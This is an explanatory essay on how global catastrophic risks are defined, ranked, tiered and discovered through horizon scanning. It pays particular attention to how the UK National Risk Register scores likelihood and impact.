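# Ranking Catastrophic Risks and Using Public Input to Classify Them

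## What it means to rank catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event severe enough to set back human civilization worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and, in recent lists, artificial intelligence (AI). National governments, international organizations, research institutes and commercial forecasting firms keep ordered lists of these risks and revise them every year or every few years. Risks near the top can receive money, planning and public attention that lower-ranked risks will not.

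Before anyone scores anything, though, somebody has to decide how bad an event must be to belong on the list at all.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The US Congress defined both existential and global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6*, which now contains the Act's definitions, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human ...". Global catastrophic risk is broader and includes events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". (An earlier Senate bill also had the word "destroy" in that phrase, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The omission probably changes nothing, since an event that destroys civilization also harms it.) The Act also defines "threats" of both kinds as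 anything that may cause systemic failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilization. Its six examples are the same as those above, except that it lists "emerging technologies" instead of AI.

The infrastructure half of that definition omits the word "global." Read literally, it would include a threat that could knock out one country's power grid without affecting any other country. Congress presumably didn't want a list that long, but a few words in a definition can considerably change how many threats qualify.

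Congress also did not put a number on "significantly harm". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that the research organization RAND carried out under the Act, discusses a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) cites an older proposal to set the threshold at a quarter of the world's population, which is now about two billion people. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets the first threshold but falls far short of the second.

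Baum and Barrett regard such cut-offs as arbitrary. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so the lower cut-off, taken literally, would make both global catastrophes every year. They infer that the threshold is meant for new and sudden events. But that reading also excludes slow damage, such as the gradual harm from a warming climate, and a count of deaths and dollars would not capture a breakdown of government that kills few people. Willis and colleagues therefore kept the threshold as one measure among several.

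For existential risk, the statutory definition is narrower than those most academic writers use. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares the best-known definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Nick Bostrom, who did much to start the field, includes both premature extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of what intelligent life from Earth could have become. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

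The wider wording covers several kinds of event that the Act's definition excludes, none of which requires human extinction. A war or a pandemic might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might take over the whole world and use technology to stay in power permanently, which could happen without any deaths. Extreme climate change might permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support.

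People who agree on the climate science can still disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk, because they define the term differently. Willis and colleagues used the extinction definition and did not class climate change as an existential risk. In *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary on their assessment, Pielke concluded that it is not one. Under Greaves's wider definition, it can be one if the warming is severe enough and the loss is permanent.

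Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, object to the wider definition because nobody can measure lost potential. On a generous view of what humans could be, even ageing would qualify. So they use extinction as a fixed point and rank other catastrophes above or below it.

Greaves offers a more exact version of the wide definition. Let *V* be the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, *V*(E) its expected value given that event E happens, and *V*(X) its expected value given that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. E is then an existential catastrophe if

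*V* − *V*(E) > α × (*V* − *V*(X)),

where α is some large fraction; Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. This copes with a case that defeats simpler wordings. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has not destroyed humanity's potential in the strict sense, because a good future remains possible, yet it has wiped out most of the expected value. The price is that someone has to estimate *V*. And a regime that removed 70% of it would be existential with α at 50% and not with α at 90%.

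Extinction is easier to check, though its definition is also unsettled. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers apply the word once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what "humanity" is. People compiling a list of risks can work with that ambiguity. Leaving "existential risk" undefined is a bigger problem, because the claim that climate change is an existential risk is hard to defend if the term means extinction but can reasonably be argued if it means lost potential.

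### Rankings, tiers and types

One way to place the risks on a list is to rank them, which means ordering them from first to last. One of the best known rankings is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), for which more than 1,300 experts judged the likely severity of 33 risks over one, two and ten years. In the two-year ranking, extreme weather is fourth, pollution ninth, an economic downturn eleventh and inflation 21st. Inflation is included because a risk need only harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources to qualify. The order changes with the time horizon. The Forum found that harmful outcomes of AI climb further than any other risk between the short-term and long-term rankings.

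A tier is a group of risks that people treat alike and do not rank against each other. Turchin and Denkenberger proposed six tiers, each with a colour and a matching level of action, which they took from earlier work by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

| Tier | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Matching action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Economy on an extreme war footing | A world war about to begin |
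| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, sweeping regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |

"Ranking Catastrophic Risks and Using Public Input to Classify Them" defends such broad bands on the grounds that action rarely depends on the exact figure. Preparations for an asteroid would be nearly the same whether it had a 5% or a 25% chance of hitting. That is a fair point, but as chances of extinction, those two figures fall on either side of the paper's own 10% line and so call for quite different responses. Some risks will fall close to a boundary wherever it is drawn.

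A classification by type groups risks by how they work, without ranking their severity. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) describe each risk by the critical system it would break, the way the damage would spread around the world, and the failure that would let this happen. For a large asteroid, the critical system is the food supply, the damage spreads as dust that blocks sunlight, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid. A volcanic supereruption and a nuclear war could darken the sky in much the same way. A ranking might place these risks far apart, but the classification groups them together, so a planner can see that growing food without sunlight would help against all three.

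### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

Ranking risks or sorting them into tiers requires some measure of their size, which can combine likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the probability that an event will happen within a stated period, and impact is the harm if it does. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss.

Willis and colleagues put the yearly probability of a supereruption at 0.000067, or about once in 15,000 years. Asteroids about three kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hit Earth roughly once in 10 million years. The death tolls are far less certain, so this example assumes that the eruption would kill one billion people and the asteroid all eight billion.

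- Supereruption: 0.000067 × 1 billion = 67,000 expected deaths a year
- Asteroid: 0.0000001 × 8 billion = 800 expected deaths a year

The eruption comes out more than 80 times worse, although the asteroid is much the deadlier event.

That sum leaves out everyone not yet born. Willis and colleagues mention an estimate that, under certain assumptions, perhaps 80 trillion more people could live. If human extinction counts as the loss of all those lives too, the asteroid's expected loss rises to about eight million lives a year, far above the eruption's. But Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that any catastrophe with a billion deaths carries at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. Adding that assumption raises the eruption's expected loss to about 54 million lives a year, which puts it ahead of the asteroid again. The ranking changed twice because the assumptions changed, without any new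 evidence about volcanoes or asteroids.

Baum and Barrett make a similar point against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that extinction would be vastly worse than the death of 99% of humanity. They reply that his argument assumes the remaining 1% would recover. If they never recovered, the two losses would be comparable.

Some people reject ranking risks by expected loss. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, complained of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". People whose moral views start from justice or from duties to their own community may give a likely harm to vulnerable people now priority over a remote chance of extinction. Defenders of ranking by expected loss find those views parochial. A body that uses this method takes a side in the argument, whether or not its staff realize it.

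### What the list is for

Even an agreed figure for expected loss would not settle the order, because people use these lists for different jobs.

For a public warning, the size of a risk and how soon it could happen matter most. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the Sun is practically certain to become a red giant, but that is too far off to need a warning now. Emergency planners need to know what harm a catastrophe would do more than what would cause it. Elsewhere in the same Act, according to the U.S. Code, Congress ordered a strategy for supplying food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and told planners to assume that multiple levels of critical infrastructure had already failed. Much of that strategy would be the same whether the cause was a volcano or a war.

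A ranking used to allocate a budget should compare how much each option would reduce risk for the money. Baum and Barrett measure this by dividing the reduction in the probability of catastrophe by its cost. Suppose a billion dollars could either cut a 1-in-100 risk by a hundredth of its size or halve a 1-in-1,000 risk. The first option would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and the second by 0.05, so spending on the smaller risk would be five times as effective. The formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, which Baum and Barrett admit is a simplification. Choosing what to fund then resembles packing a knapsack, where several small items may together be worth more than one big item that takes up all the room.

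Ranking risks by tractability can reverse a ranking by size. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, while asteroid deflection has reached the experimental stage. It might therefore make sense to spend prevention money on asteroids, even if a supereruption has the larger expected loss. Spending on emergency food could help in either disaster.

Neglect matters when the first researcher or the first million dollars does the most good. An enormous danger can already have all the specialists it can use. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, one of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples, therefore scores problems by scale, neglect and solvability. Research funders have particular reason to do the same. Avin and colleagues want to use their classification to find combinations of system and spread that nobody has studied. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*,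 proposes to value a piece of research by how much it would improve the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk.

The size of a risk still matters, since no project can remove more risk than there is. But a body that combines size, tractability and neglect into one score will produce a ranking that suits neither planners nor funders. It does better to decide what the ranking is for before choosing a measure.

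### The revision cycle

Ranking catastrophic risks is a repeated process, whatever its purpose. People identify candidate risks, score them for likelihood and impact, and assign each a rank, tier or type. They then publish the result, take comments and revise it. A revision may reclassify a risk, which means moving it to another tier or category, adding it to the list or removing it.

Organisations differ in how much of this work they make public. The British government publishes a National Risk Register. RAND published its method for comparing threats to US homeland security, but the companion volume on the threats themselves is closed to the general public. In the 2022 Act, Congress required officials to consult experts, list even very unlikely threats, and estimate likelihood and consequences separately, but it gave ordinary citizens no stated role. Whoever keeps the list decides separately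 whether to take public submissions, meaning comments or evidence that anyone may send in. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) urged researchers on extinction and global catastrophe to democratise their policy recommendations.

How often rankings are published also varies. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Eurasia Group, which relies on its own analysts, both publish every year, according to a survey of such lists by the World Academy of Art and Science. Congress chose a ten-year interval for the American assessment. Pielke would prefer one every year or two, and notes that COVID-19 arrived after a long period in which most scientists and policy makers had given little attention to pandemics.

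## How new risks are found and added to the list

Unlike nuclear war or asteroids, a danger that few people have heard of is hard to notice. The usual way to find such dangers is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of risks not yet on the list. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on biological invasions, uses a strict definition of the term that excludes asking specialists to name their hot topics, since that only catalogues scattered ideas.

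Two series of scans have detailed published methods. The Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and colleagues have run a scan on nature conservation every year since 2009. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the other series, on bioengineering, and published results in 2017 and 2020, with Sutherland among the authors. Both series cover opportunities as well as threats, and neither focuses on catastrophes, but the procedure would be much the same for a list of catastrophic risks. Some of the finds could also belong on such a list. For example, the latest conservation scan included mirror life, which is cells built from mirror-image molecules that might evade both immune systems and existing antimicrobial drugs.

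### From a long list to a short one

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, began with 26 scientists, practitioners and policy makers. Each sent in two to five issues that were, ideally, largely unknown and might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own research and reached about 700 people by email, on social media and in conversation. This produced 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about funding shifts that were already happening and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88.

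Each participant then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. People tire of scoring, so the organisers gave out the list in three orders. They turned the scores into ranks and kept roughly the top 35, with some adjustments. They flagged three issues as too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping a flagged issue, and they saved one of the three.

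Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five shortlisted issues that other people had submitted. At the workshop, the group discussed the 35 issues one at a time and scored each again at the end of its discussion. The 15 with the best median ranks made the final list. This method is a modified Delphi study, in which people answer privately, hear each other's reasons and may then change their answers.

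The two bioengineering scans followed nearly the same steps. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports the second.

| Scan | Participants | Issues scored | Shortlist | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation 2026 | 26 | 88 | 35 | 15 |
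| Bioengineering 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering 2020 | 38 (25 at the workshop) | 83 | 41 | 20 |

The wording of an issue can affect whether it makes the list. Wintle and colleagues found that broad topics tend to outscore specific ones, although a topic like "regulation of bioengineering" is too vague to guide decisions. They therefore showed participants one example at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the third. In that example, research that could be used for both good and harm was too broad, a single symposium on one kind of such research was too narrow, and the changing regulation of experiments that give microbes new abilities was about right.

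The method of combining scores matters too. Some people spread their scores across the whole scale and others bunch them in the middle, so both bioengineering teams converted each score *x* into a z-score,

z = (x − m) / s,

where *m* is the average of that person's scores and *s* their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two people both average 500, one with a spread of 50 and the other with a spread of 250. A 600 from the first gives z = 2 and a 750 from the second gives z = 1, so the lower score counts for more.

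The conservation scan instead uses median ranks, which is a problem when looking for catastrophic risks. If 12 of the 26 participants rank an issue first and the other 14 rank it fiftieth, its median rank is 50. A danger that only a minority recognizes will not get through unless that minority persuades some of the others at the workshop.

Participants do seem to persuade one another. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that the discussion worked. They may be right, but 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so a different group gave the second set of scores. First-round scores are also fairly noisy. Wintle and colleagues found that the typical correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order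 and 0 means no relation. Agreement across the group was well above chance, but individual rankings differed so much that some issues would probably have moved in a second scoring even without discussion.

### How well past scans did

After the tenth annual conservation scan, the organisers checked how the 15 topics in the first, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, had developed. Their review, *Ten Years On*, traced the topics through the scientific literature and the news media. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. Twelve conservation organisations had also become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them.

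The review had nothing to compare its result of 11 out of 15 with. Perhaps most topics that a group of conservation scientists might have named in 2009 would have grown over the next decade. Researchers could test this by following the candidates that the panel rejected. If those grew as much as the chosen ones, the scoring did not help the panel pick better topics. Kemp and colleagues published their anonymised score sheets, so somebody could eventually run this test on the 2020 bioengineering scan.

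The review also could not show what the scan had missed, because it started from the list and traced what became of each item. Counting the misses would require starting from the issues that mattered most in 2019 and checking how many the panel had named ten years earlier. A scan could be right about all 15 of its topics and still have overlooked the biggest development of the decade. Missing a risk is the most serious error for a list of catastrophic risks, because that risk may get no preparation at all, whereas a false alarm wastes some research time.

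It can be hard to tell whether a scan correctly identified a risk, even in hindsight. Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six issues from their 2016 scan, including unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreats. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans this fishing for at least 16 years. Either the scan raised a false alarm or it gave a good warning that governments acted on, and they concede that nobody can tell whether naming an issue changed what happened to it. Another of the six issues was artificial superintelligence, which they say has developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process images and draw maps, but these uses are only loosely related to superintelligence.

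Predicting when an issue will become relevant is even harder. In a 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues listed adaptable vaccine and treatment platforms for new pandemics among the issues that would be most relevant more than ten years later. Kemp and colleagues report that researchers were testing COVID-19 vaccine candidates developed from such platforms in 2020.

### Finding what the network already knows

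The main weakness of horizon scanning is that the candidates come from the participants and the people they know. If nobody in that circle is talking about a danger, it has little chance of reaching the first list, and later scoring cannot add it. Of the roughly 700 people consulted for the 2026 conservation scan, somewhat more than a tenth were from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The first bioengineering panel came entirely from Britain and the United States, and Wintle and colleagues particularly regretted having nobody from China, where much of the research is either unpublished or hard for outsiders to find.

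In the 2020 bioengineering scan, about 68% of participants had already heard of the median issue on the final list. The conservation scan's 55% rule would have flagged at least half of that list as too well known. Specialists should know their own field, and an issue familiar to them may still be new to a government. Scans of this kind are useful, but they mostly share one group's expert knowledge with everyone else rather than discover new issues.

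The simplest remedy is to invite other people. For the 2020 scan, Kemp and colleagues recruited from six continents and made sure that half the panel was new. The list differed substantially from the 2017 list. They attribute this to the newcomers, better methods, new research and a broader definition of bioengineering, though the broader definition accounts for only two of the 20 issues. If the newcomers helped change the list, then it partly reflects who was on the panel. Wider recruitment is hard to sustain. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those who missed the workshop.

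Kemp and colleagues also tried using devil's advocates. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six made the shortlist and four made the final 20. At the average success rate, about two of the nine would have made the final 20, so the difference could easily be luck. The proposals were also only slightly less familiar than the rest. On average, 68% of participants had heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. Leaving out the two best-known proposals lowers the figure to 61%, but there is no good reason to leave them out.

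Other rules were meant to stop the person who proposed an issue from dominating its discussion. At least two "cynics" researched each issue beforehand, and the proposer could not speak until three other people had. These rules probably improve the judgments, but they cannot add an issue that nobody proposed.

A scan for new risks needs a starting point other than its participants' contacts. *Trouble on the horizon* recommends first mapping the political, economic and technological forces driving change, then looking for signals within that map. The NIHR Innovation Observatory's *Bioengineering Game Changing Technology* (2026) started with a broad text search and grouped the terms it found into clusters. An organisation can also ask the public to suggest risks.

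The classification by Avin and colleagues offers another starting point, because its first two parts, the critical system that fails and the way the failure spreads, make a grid. Critical systems run from physical and biological ones up to ecosystems and human institutions. The ways of spreading include winds and ocean currents, human networks such as air travel, and anything that copies itself, whether a virus, a computer worm or an idea. Avin and colleagues filled in the grid with eight scenarios:

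- asteroid impact
- volcanic supereruption
- natural pandemic
- engineered pathogen
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- weaponised AI
- the shock of suddenly stopping a geoengineering programme

Some squares then hold several scenarios and others none. For each empty square, researchers can ask whether that system could fail worldwide by that route and, if so, what would cause it. These questions might not come up in conversation. The system may not be able to fail that way, but working through combinations can also produce scenarios outside the original eight. For example, Avin and colleagues describe a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents.

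The grid has limits. Avin and colleagues chose the eight scenarios partly because they were familiar, so a square may be empty only because its scenario is less famous. They also left out the third part, failures of prevention, because it would split every scenario into many. A pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases needs different precautions from one that escapes from a laboratory, yet both sit in the same squares. Filling in the grid properly would also take experts from many fields, so the problem of whom to ask partly remains. Avin and colleagues do not claim that even a complete search would rule out surprises, but the grid does show gaps that would go unnoticed if people were only asked to name risks.

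### What gets onto an official list

Governments do not necessarily list every risk they find. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment and shows what kind of risk gets added. The Cabinet Office announced seven new entries in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). That announcement and the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) together appear to name eight, though the entries on police systems and criminal justice may be the same.

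| New entry | What the government linked it to |
|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | The CrowdStrike IT outage of July 2024 |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported cyber attacks on the water sector |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology; advances in AI |
| Other disruption of data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Advances in AI |
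| Interference in democracy | State threats; new rules on political donations |
| Disruption of the criminal justice system | Possible sudden strain on essential services |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | Possible sudden strain on essential services |

At least two of the eight followed events that the government cites, and other events may have prompted entries without being mentioned. The other six were added in response to pressures that were already widely known, and none looks like the early signal that a horizon scan is meant to catch. The government also revised an existing entry, on a national power cut, after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. It raised its estimate of the harm from a water supply failure after further analysis rather than after a disaster.

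Adding a risk to the register after it has happened somewhere is reasonable for ordinary emergencies. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool rather than a prediction, and planners can learn from a real IT outage which services fail first. The approach works badly for global catastrophes, because the first event may be the one the register was meant to prevent.

Both methods can miss the same risk, as the example of AI shows. In February 2026 a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for a continuous problem that does its damage gradually. A sudden loss of control would not fit that description, and it is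 not among the new entries the government named in July. A horizon scan might well exclude it too, because it is too well known. Wintle and colleagues dropped extreme harm by small malicious groups for that reason, and other issues as too improbable or too far off, though they admitted that such issues can be good candidates.

The register includes "Disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Planners can prepare for it because they know roughly how a pandemic affects hospitals, workplaces and supply chains.

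## How risks are sorted by likelihood and impact

Once Disease X is on the register, British officials have to decide how it compares with a flood or a cyber attack. They place each risk on a grid, called a risk matrix, by scoring its likelihood and impact in bands from 1 to 5. The 2026 register has 95 entries, made up of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials add a linked scenario when another version of a risk would do quite different damage or need different plans. For example, coastal, river and surface water flooding each have their own entry.

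The matrix does not rank the risks. Those in the same cell are unordered, and readers must decide whether a catastrophic event with a 0.5% chance should come before a lesser one with a 20% chance. This may matter little to planners. The Cabinet Office explains in *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, that officials choose risks that represent the whole range so that planners can prepare for the consequences many risks share.

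### The two scales

Officials measure likelihood as the chance that a scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious threats such as terrorism, because threats can change much faster. Government departments use data, models and expert analysis to estimate a percentage for accidents and natural hazards. For threats, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage.

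The Cabinet Office uses one scale for both so that people can compare them like for like, but the different periods get in the way. If the yearly chance stays constant, a chance *P* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly chance of

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Applying this to the five bands gives two different sets of yearly figures.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance for a hazard | Yearly chance for a malicious threat |
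|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

A cyber attack is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood with the same percentage. The shorter period is reasonable, since nobody can say much about a terrorist group's plans five years ahead, but a reader comparing two risks in the same column needs to know that the periods differ.

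Each band starts at five times the level of the one before. This logarithmic scale lets officials show very large differences on one page. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

For impact, officials score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5: harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. They then combine the seven scores into one, and the UK government says that the most severe consequences drive the result. With a simple average, a disease that scores 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would get about 1.6 and rank below a recession that scores 2 for everything. Letting the worst harms drive the score suits a list of emergencies better, although a risk with one extreme harm can then score the same as a risk that is extreme in every way.

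The impact scale is also logarithmic. If each step up in impact also meant five times the harm, expected loss would depend only on the sum of the two scores, give or take the width of the bands. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would have about the same expected loss as one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Anyone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight would still rank the first risk higher, which the grid allows.

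### One risk from scenario to cell

The Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic entry. Under the British system, the department that deals with a subject day to day owns its risks, so it scores them and leads the planning.

The first step is to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. *Pandemic*, the Cabinet Office's entry in the 2023 register, assumes a scenario in which half the population falls ill, and its other figures follow from that assumption.

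- People who fall ill: 50% of about 67 million, or 33.5 million
- People who need hospital care: 4% of those who fall ill, or 1.34 million
- Deaths: 2.5% of those who fall ill, or about 840,000

The emergency would last at least nine months. The 2025 register kept all these figures, according to a later UK Government paper on pandemic preparedness. The 2026 edition still assumes that up to half the population has symptoms.

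The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning it assumes that neither changes in people's behaviour nor government measures slow the disease. This assumption is useful for working out how many hospital beds the country might need, but it makes the likelihood hard to interpret. The Cabinet Office defines likelihood as the chance of the worst-case scenario itself, and a completely unmitigated pandemic has almost no chance of happening, because many people would stay at home as deaths rose, whatever ministers told them. The 5–25% in the register is presumably the chance that a pathogen capable of such damage appears. Multiplying it by 840,000 would not give a sound estimate of expected deaths, because it would leave out the effect of any response and every pandemic milder or worse than the scenario.

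The choice of pathogen is also difficult. Before COVID-19, officials had based the scenario on influenza. The Cabinet Office says in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission: through the air, through blood and sex, by touch, through food and water, and by carriers such as mosquitoes. The 2023 text had only partly made this change. It described a "respiratory" pandemic with an "unassumed" transmission route, which is nearly a contradiction. The word "respiratory" does not appear in the matching sentence of an internal assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. The 2023 wording could mislead planners, since masks and ventilation would do nothing against a disease that mosquitoes carry.

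The next step is scoring. An earlier internal assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), has separate method sections on impact, likelihood and confidence, followed by one on plotting the scenario. The confidence rating reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the scores. The 2023 register showed uncertainty with lines extending from each dot, while the summary grid in the 2026 guide shows each risk only as a number in a box.

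Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores. In the round behind the 2023 register, some panels covered a theme such as cyber risks, others covered one kind of impact across many risks, and one looked only at vulnerable people. The Cabinet Office's list of the experts' tasks includes adding information, pointing out uncertainties and helping to resolve inconsistent impact scores, but not setting the scores. The department that has to prepare for a pandemic therefore remains responsible for scoring it. That department could have a reason to score the risk too low if a high score would expose poor preparation, or too high if a high score would bring in money. Each panel now has an independent chair, which gives some protection against both.

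The pandemic is at the top impact level and in the 5–25% likelihood band. By the formula above, that is a yearly chance of 1% to 5.6%, or about once every 18 to 100 years. The loss of drinking water is in the same cell, because the government raised it to the top impact level this year. Only six entries on the grid are at that level.

The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* places pandemics one likelihood column higher than the register does, though both score worst-case scenarios over five years. It puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. Both figures could be right if the scenarios differ in severity, because a pandemic as mild as the swine flu of 2009 is far more likely than one that could kill 840,000 people in Britain. But both scenarios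 are labelled "pandemic", so a planner who looks only at the bands would think that the two teams disagree about the same event.

### Harm to Britain and harm to the world

Entry 65 in the 2026 register is a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. The government rates its impact as "significant", the second-highest level, and its likelihood as 1–5%, which puts it in the same cell of the grid as heatwaves and the three kinds of flooding.

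That placement is strange for a nuclear war, which could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The scenario may involve only a limited exchange. A simpler reason is that, according to the Cabinet Office, scoring focuses mainly on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Millions of deaths in other countries would affect the British score mostly through their effects on trade, migration and diplomacy.

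This makes sense for a government deciding how many generators and hospital beds it needs. It also means that nobody can build a list of global catastrophic risks just by combining the highest-impact risks from national registers. Each event would need a new impact score that counted everyone it harmed, and some would rank much higher or lower as a result. A failure of Britain's water supply, for instance, would drop far below a foreign nuclear war.

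### Why climate change has no cell

The matrix works for events that either happen or do not happen within a few years. Climate change is already happening, so asking whether it will occur at least once by 2031 is pointless. A single worst-case scenario would also have to cover decades of gradual damage.

The British government therefore classes it, like AI, as a chronic risk. Antimicrobial resistance, in which infections stop responding to drugs, is another. Officials left chronic risks out of the classified assessment in 2022 and the public register in 2023, partly on the grounds that they need long-term policy rather than an emergency response.

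The UK Government covers chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It lists 26 risks under seven themes, including biodiversity loss, an ageing population and the effects of AI. One of the 26, end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the government is still reviewing it. Analysts gathered evidence on the current state of each risk and had experts challenge that evidence. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They did not place the risks on a matrix because they considered the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for problems this broad and long-lasting.

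The UK Government also suggests an exercise for businesses and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writes a short scenario that combines them, and traces the consequences over periods of up to 20 years. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled workers keeps companies from hiring enough people to defend their systems.

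The argument against scoring is sound for likelihood but weaker for impact. The Cabinet Office cites an estimate that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. At that rate, it would kill 38,000 people in the UK over the register's five-year period. Officials could compare that number with the death toll of a flood or a terrorist attack, even though the deaths are spread over time. Keeping the lists separate lets officials avoid this comparison, but a finance minister still has to make it when dividing a single budget.

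Chronic risks affect the matrix indirectly. At every update, departments must give evidence of how chronic risks interact with acute events and make them worse. Climate change can therefore raise the scores for floods and heatwaves. Antimicrobial resistance could raise the score for a pandemic, since more patients would die of bacterial infections that follow the original illness.

### Emergencies that happen together

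A matrix that places each risk separately also handles combinations of risks poorly. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee made this one of its main criticisms of British planning. *Are we ready?*, its report, concluded that most current plans are out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. A power cut, a cyber attack or a medicine shortage would each have a plan, but a "polycrisis", in which several emergencies happen at once or set each other off, would not.

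The committee wants the change to begin with the risk assessment. According to *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a commentary for the consultancy SAMI, the committee recommended that the classified assessment, the public register, departmental plans and national exercises all test scenarios in which risks interact. It also told the government to stop treating emerging threats as distant or hypothetical and to include them in national risk assessments. That request is fair, because many of this year's new entries followed events or pressures that were already well known.

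The criticism applies less to chain reactions, because the register covers some of them. Officials say a national power cut would quickly bring down water, communications and transport, and those failures are part of the reason for its catastrophic impact. In its guide, the government also tells companies to check how their plans would work if power and water failed together.

Unrelated emergencies that coincide are harder to include. A pandemic and a cyber attack on hospitals could happen in the same winter, and together they might do much more damage than the sum of their scores. But 95 entries make 4,465 possible pairs, and even more groups of three, so officials would have to be selective. They could start with pairs in which one event makes the other more likely, such as a war and a cyber attack, and then look for pairs that would require the same ambulances or engineers. The mapping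 in the Chronic Risks Analysis is a step towards this.

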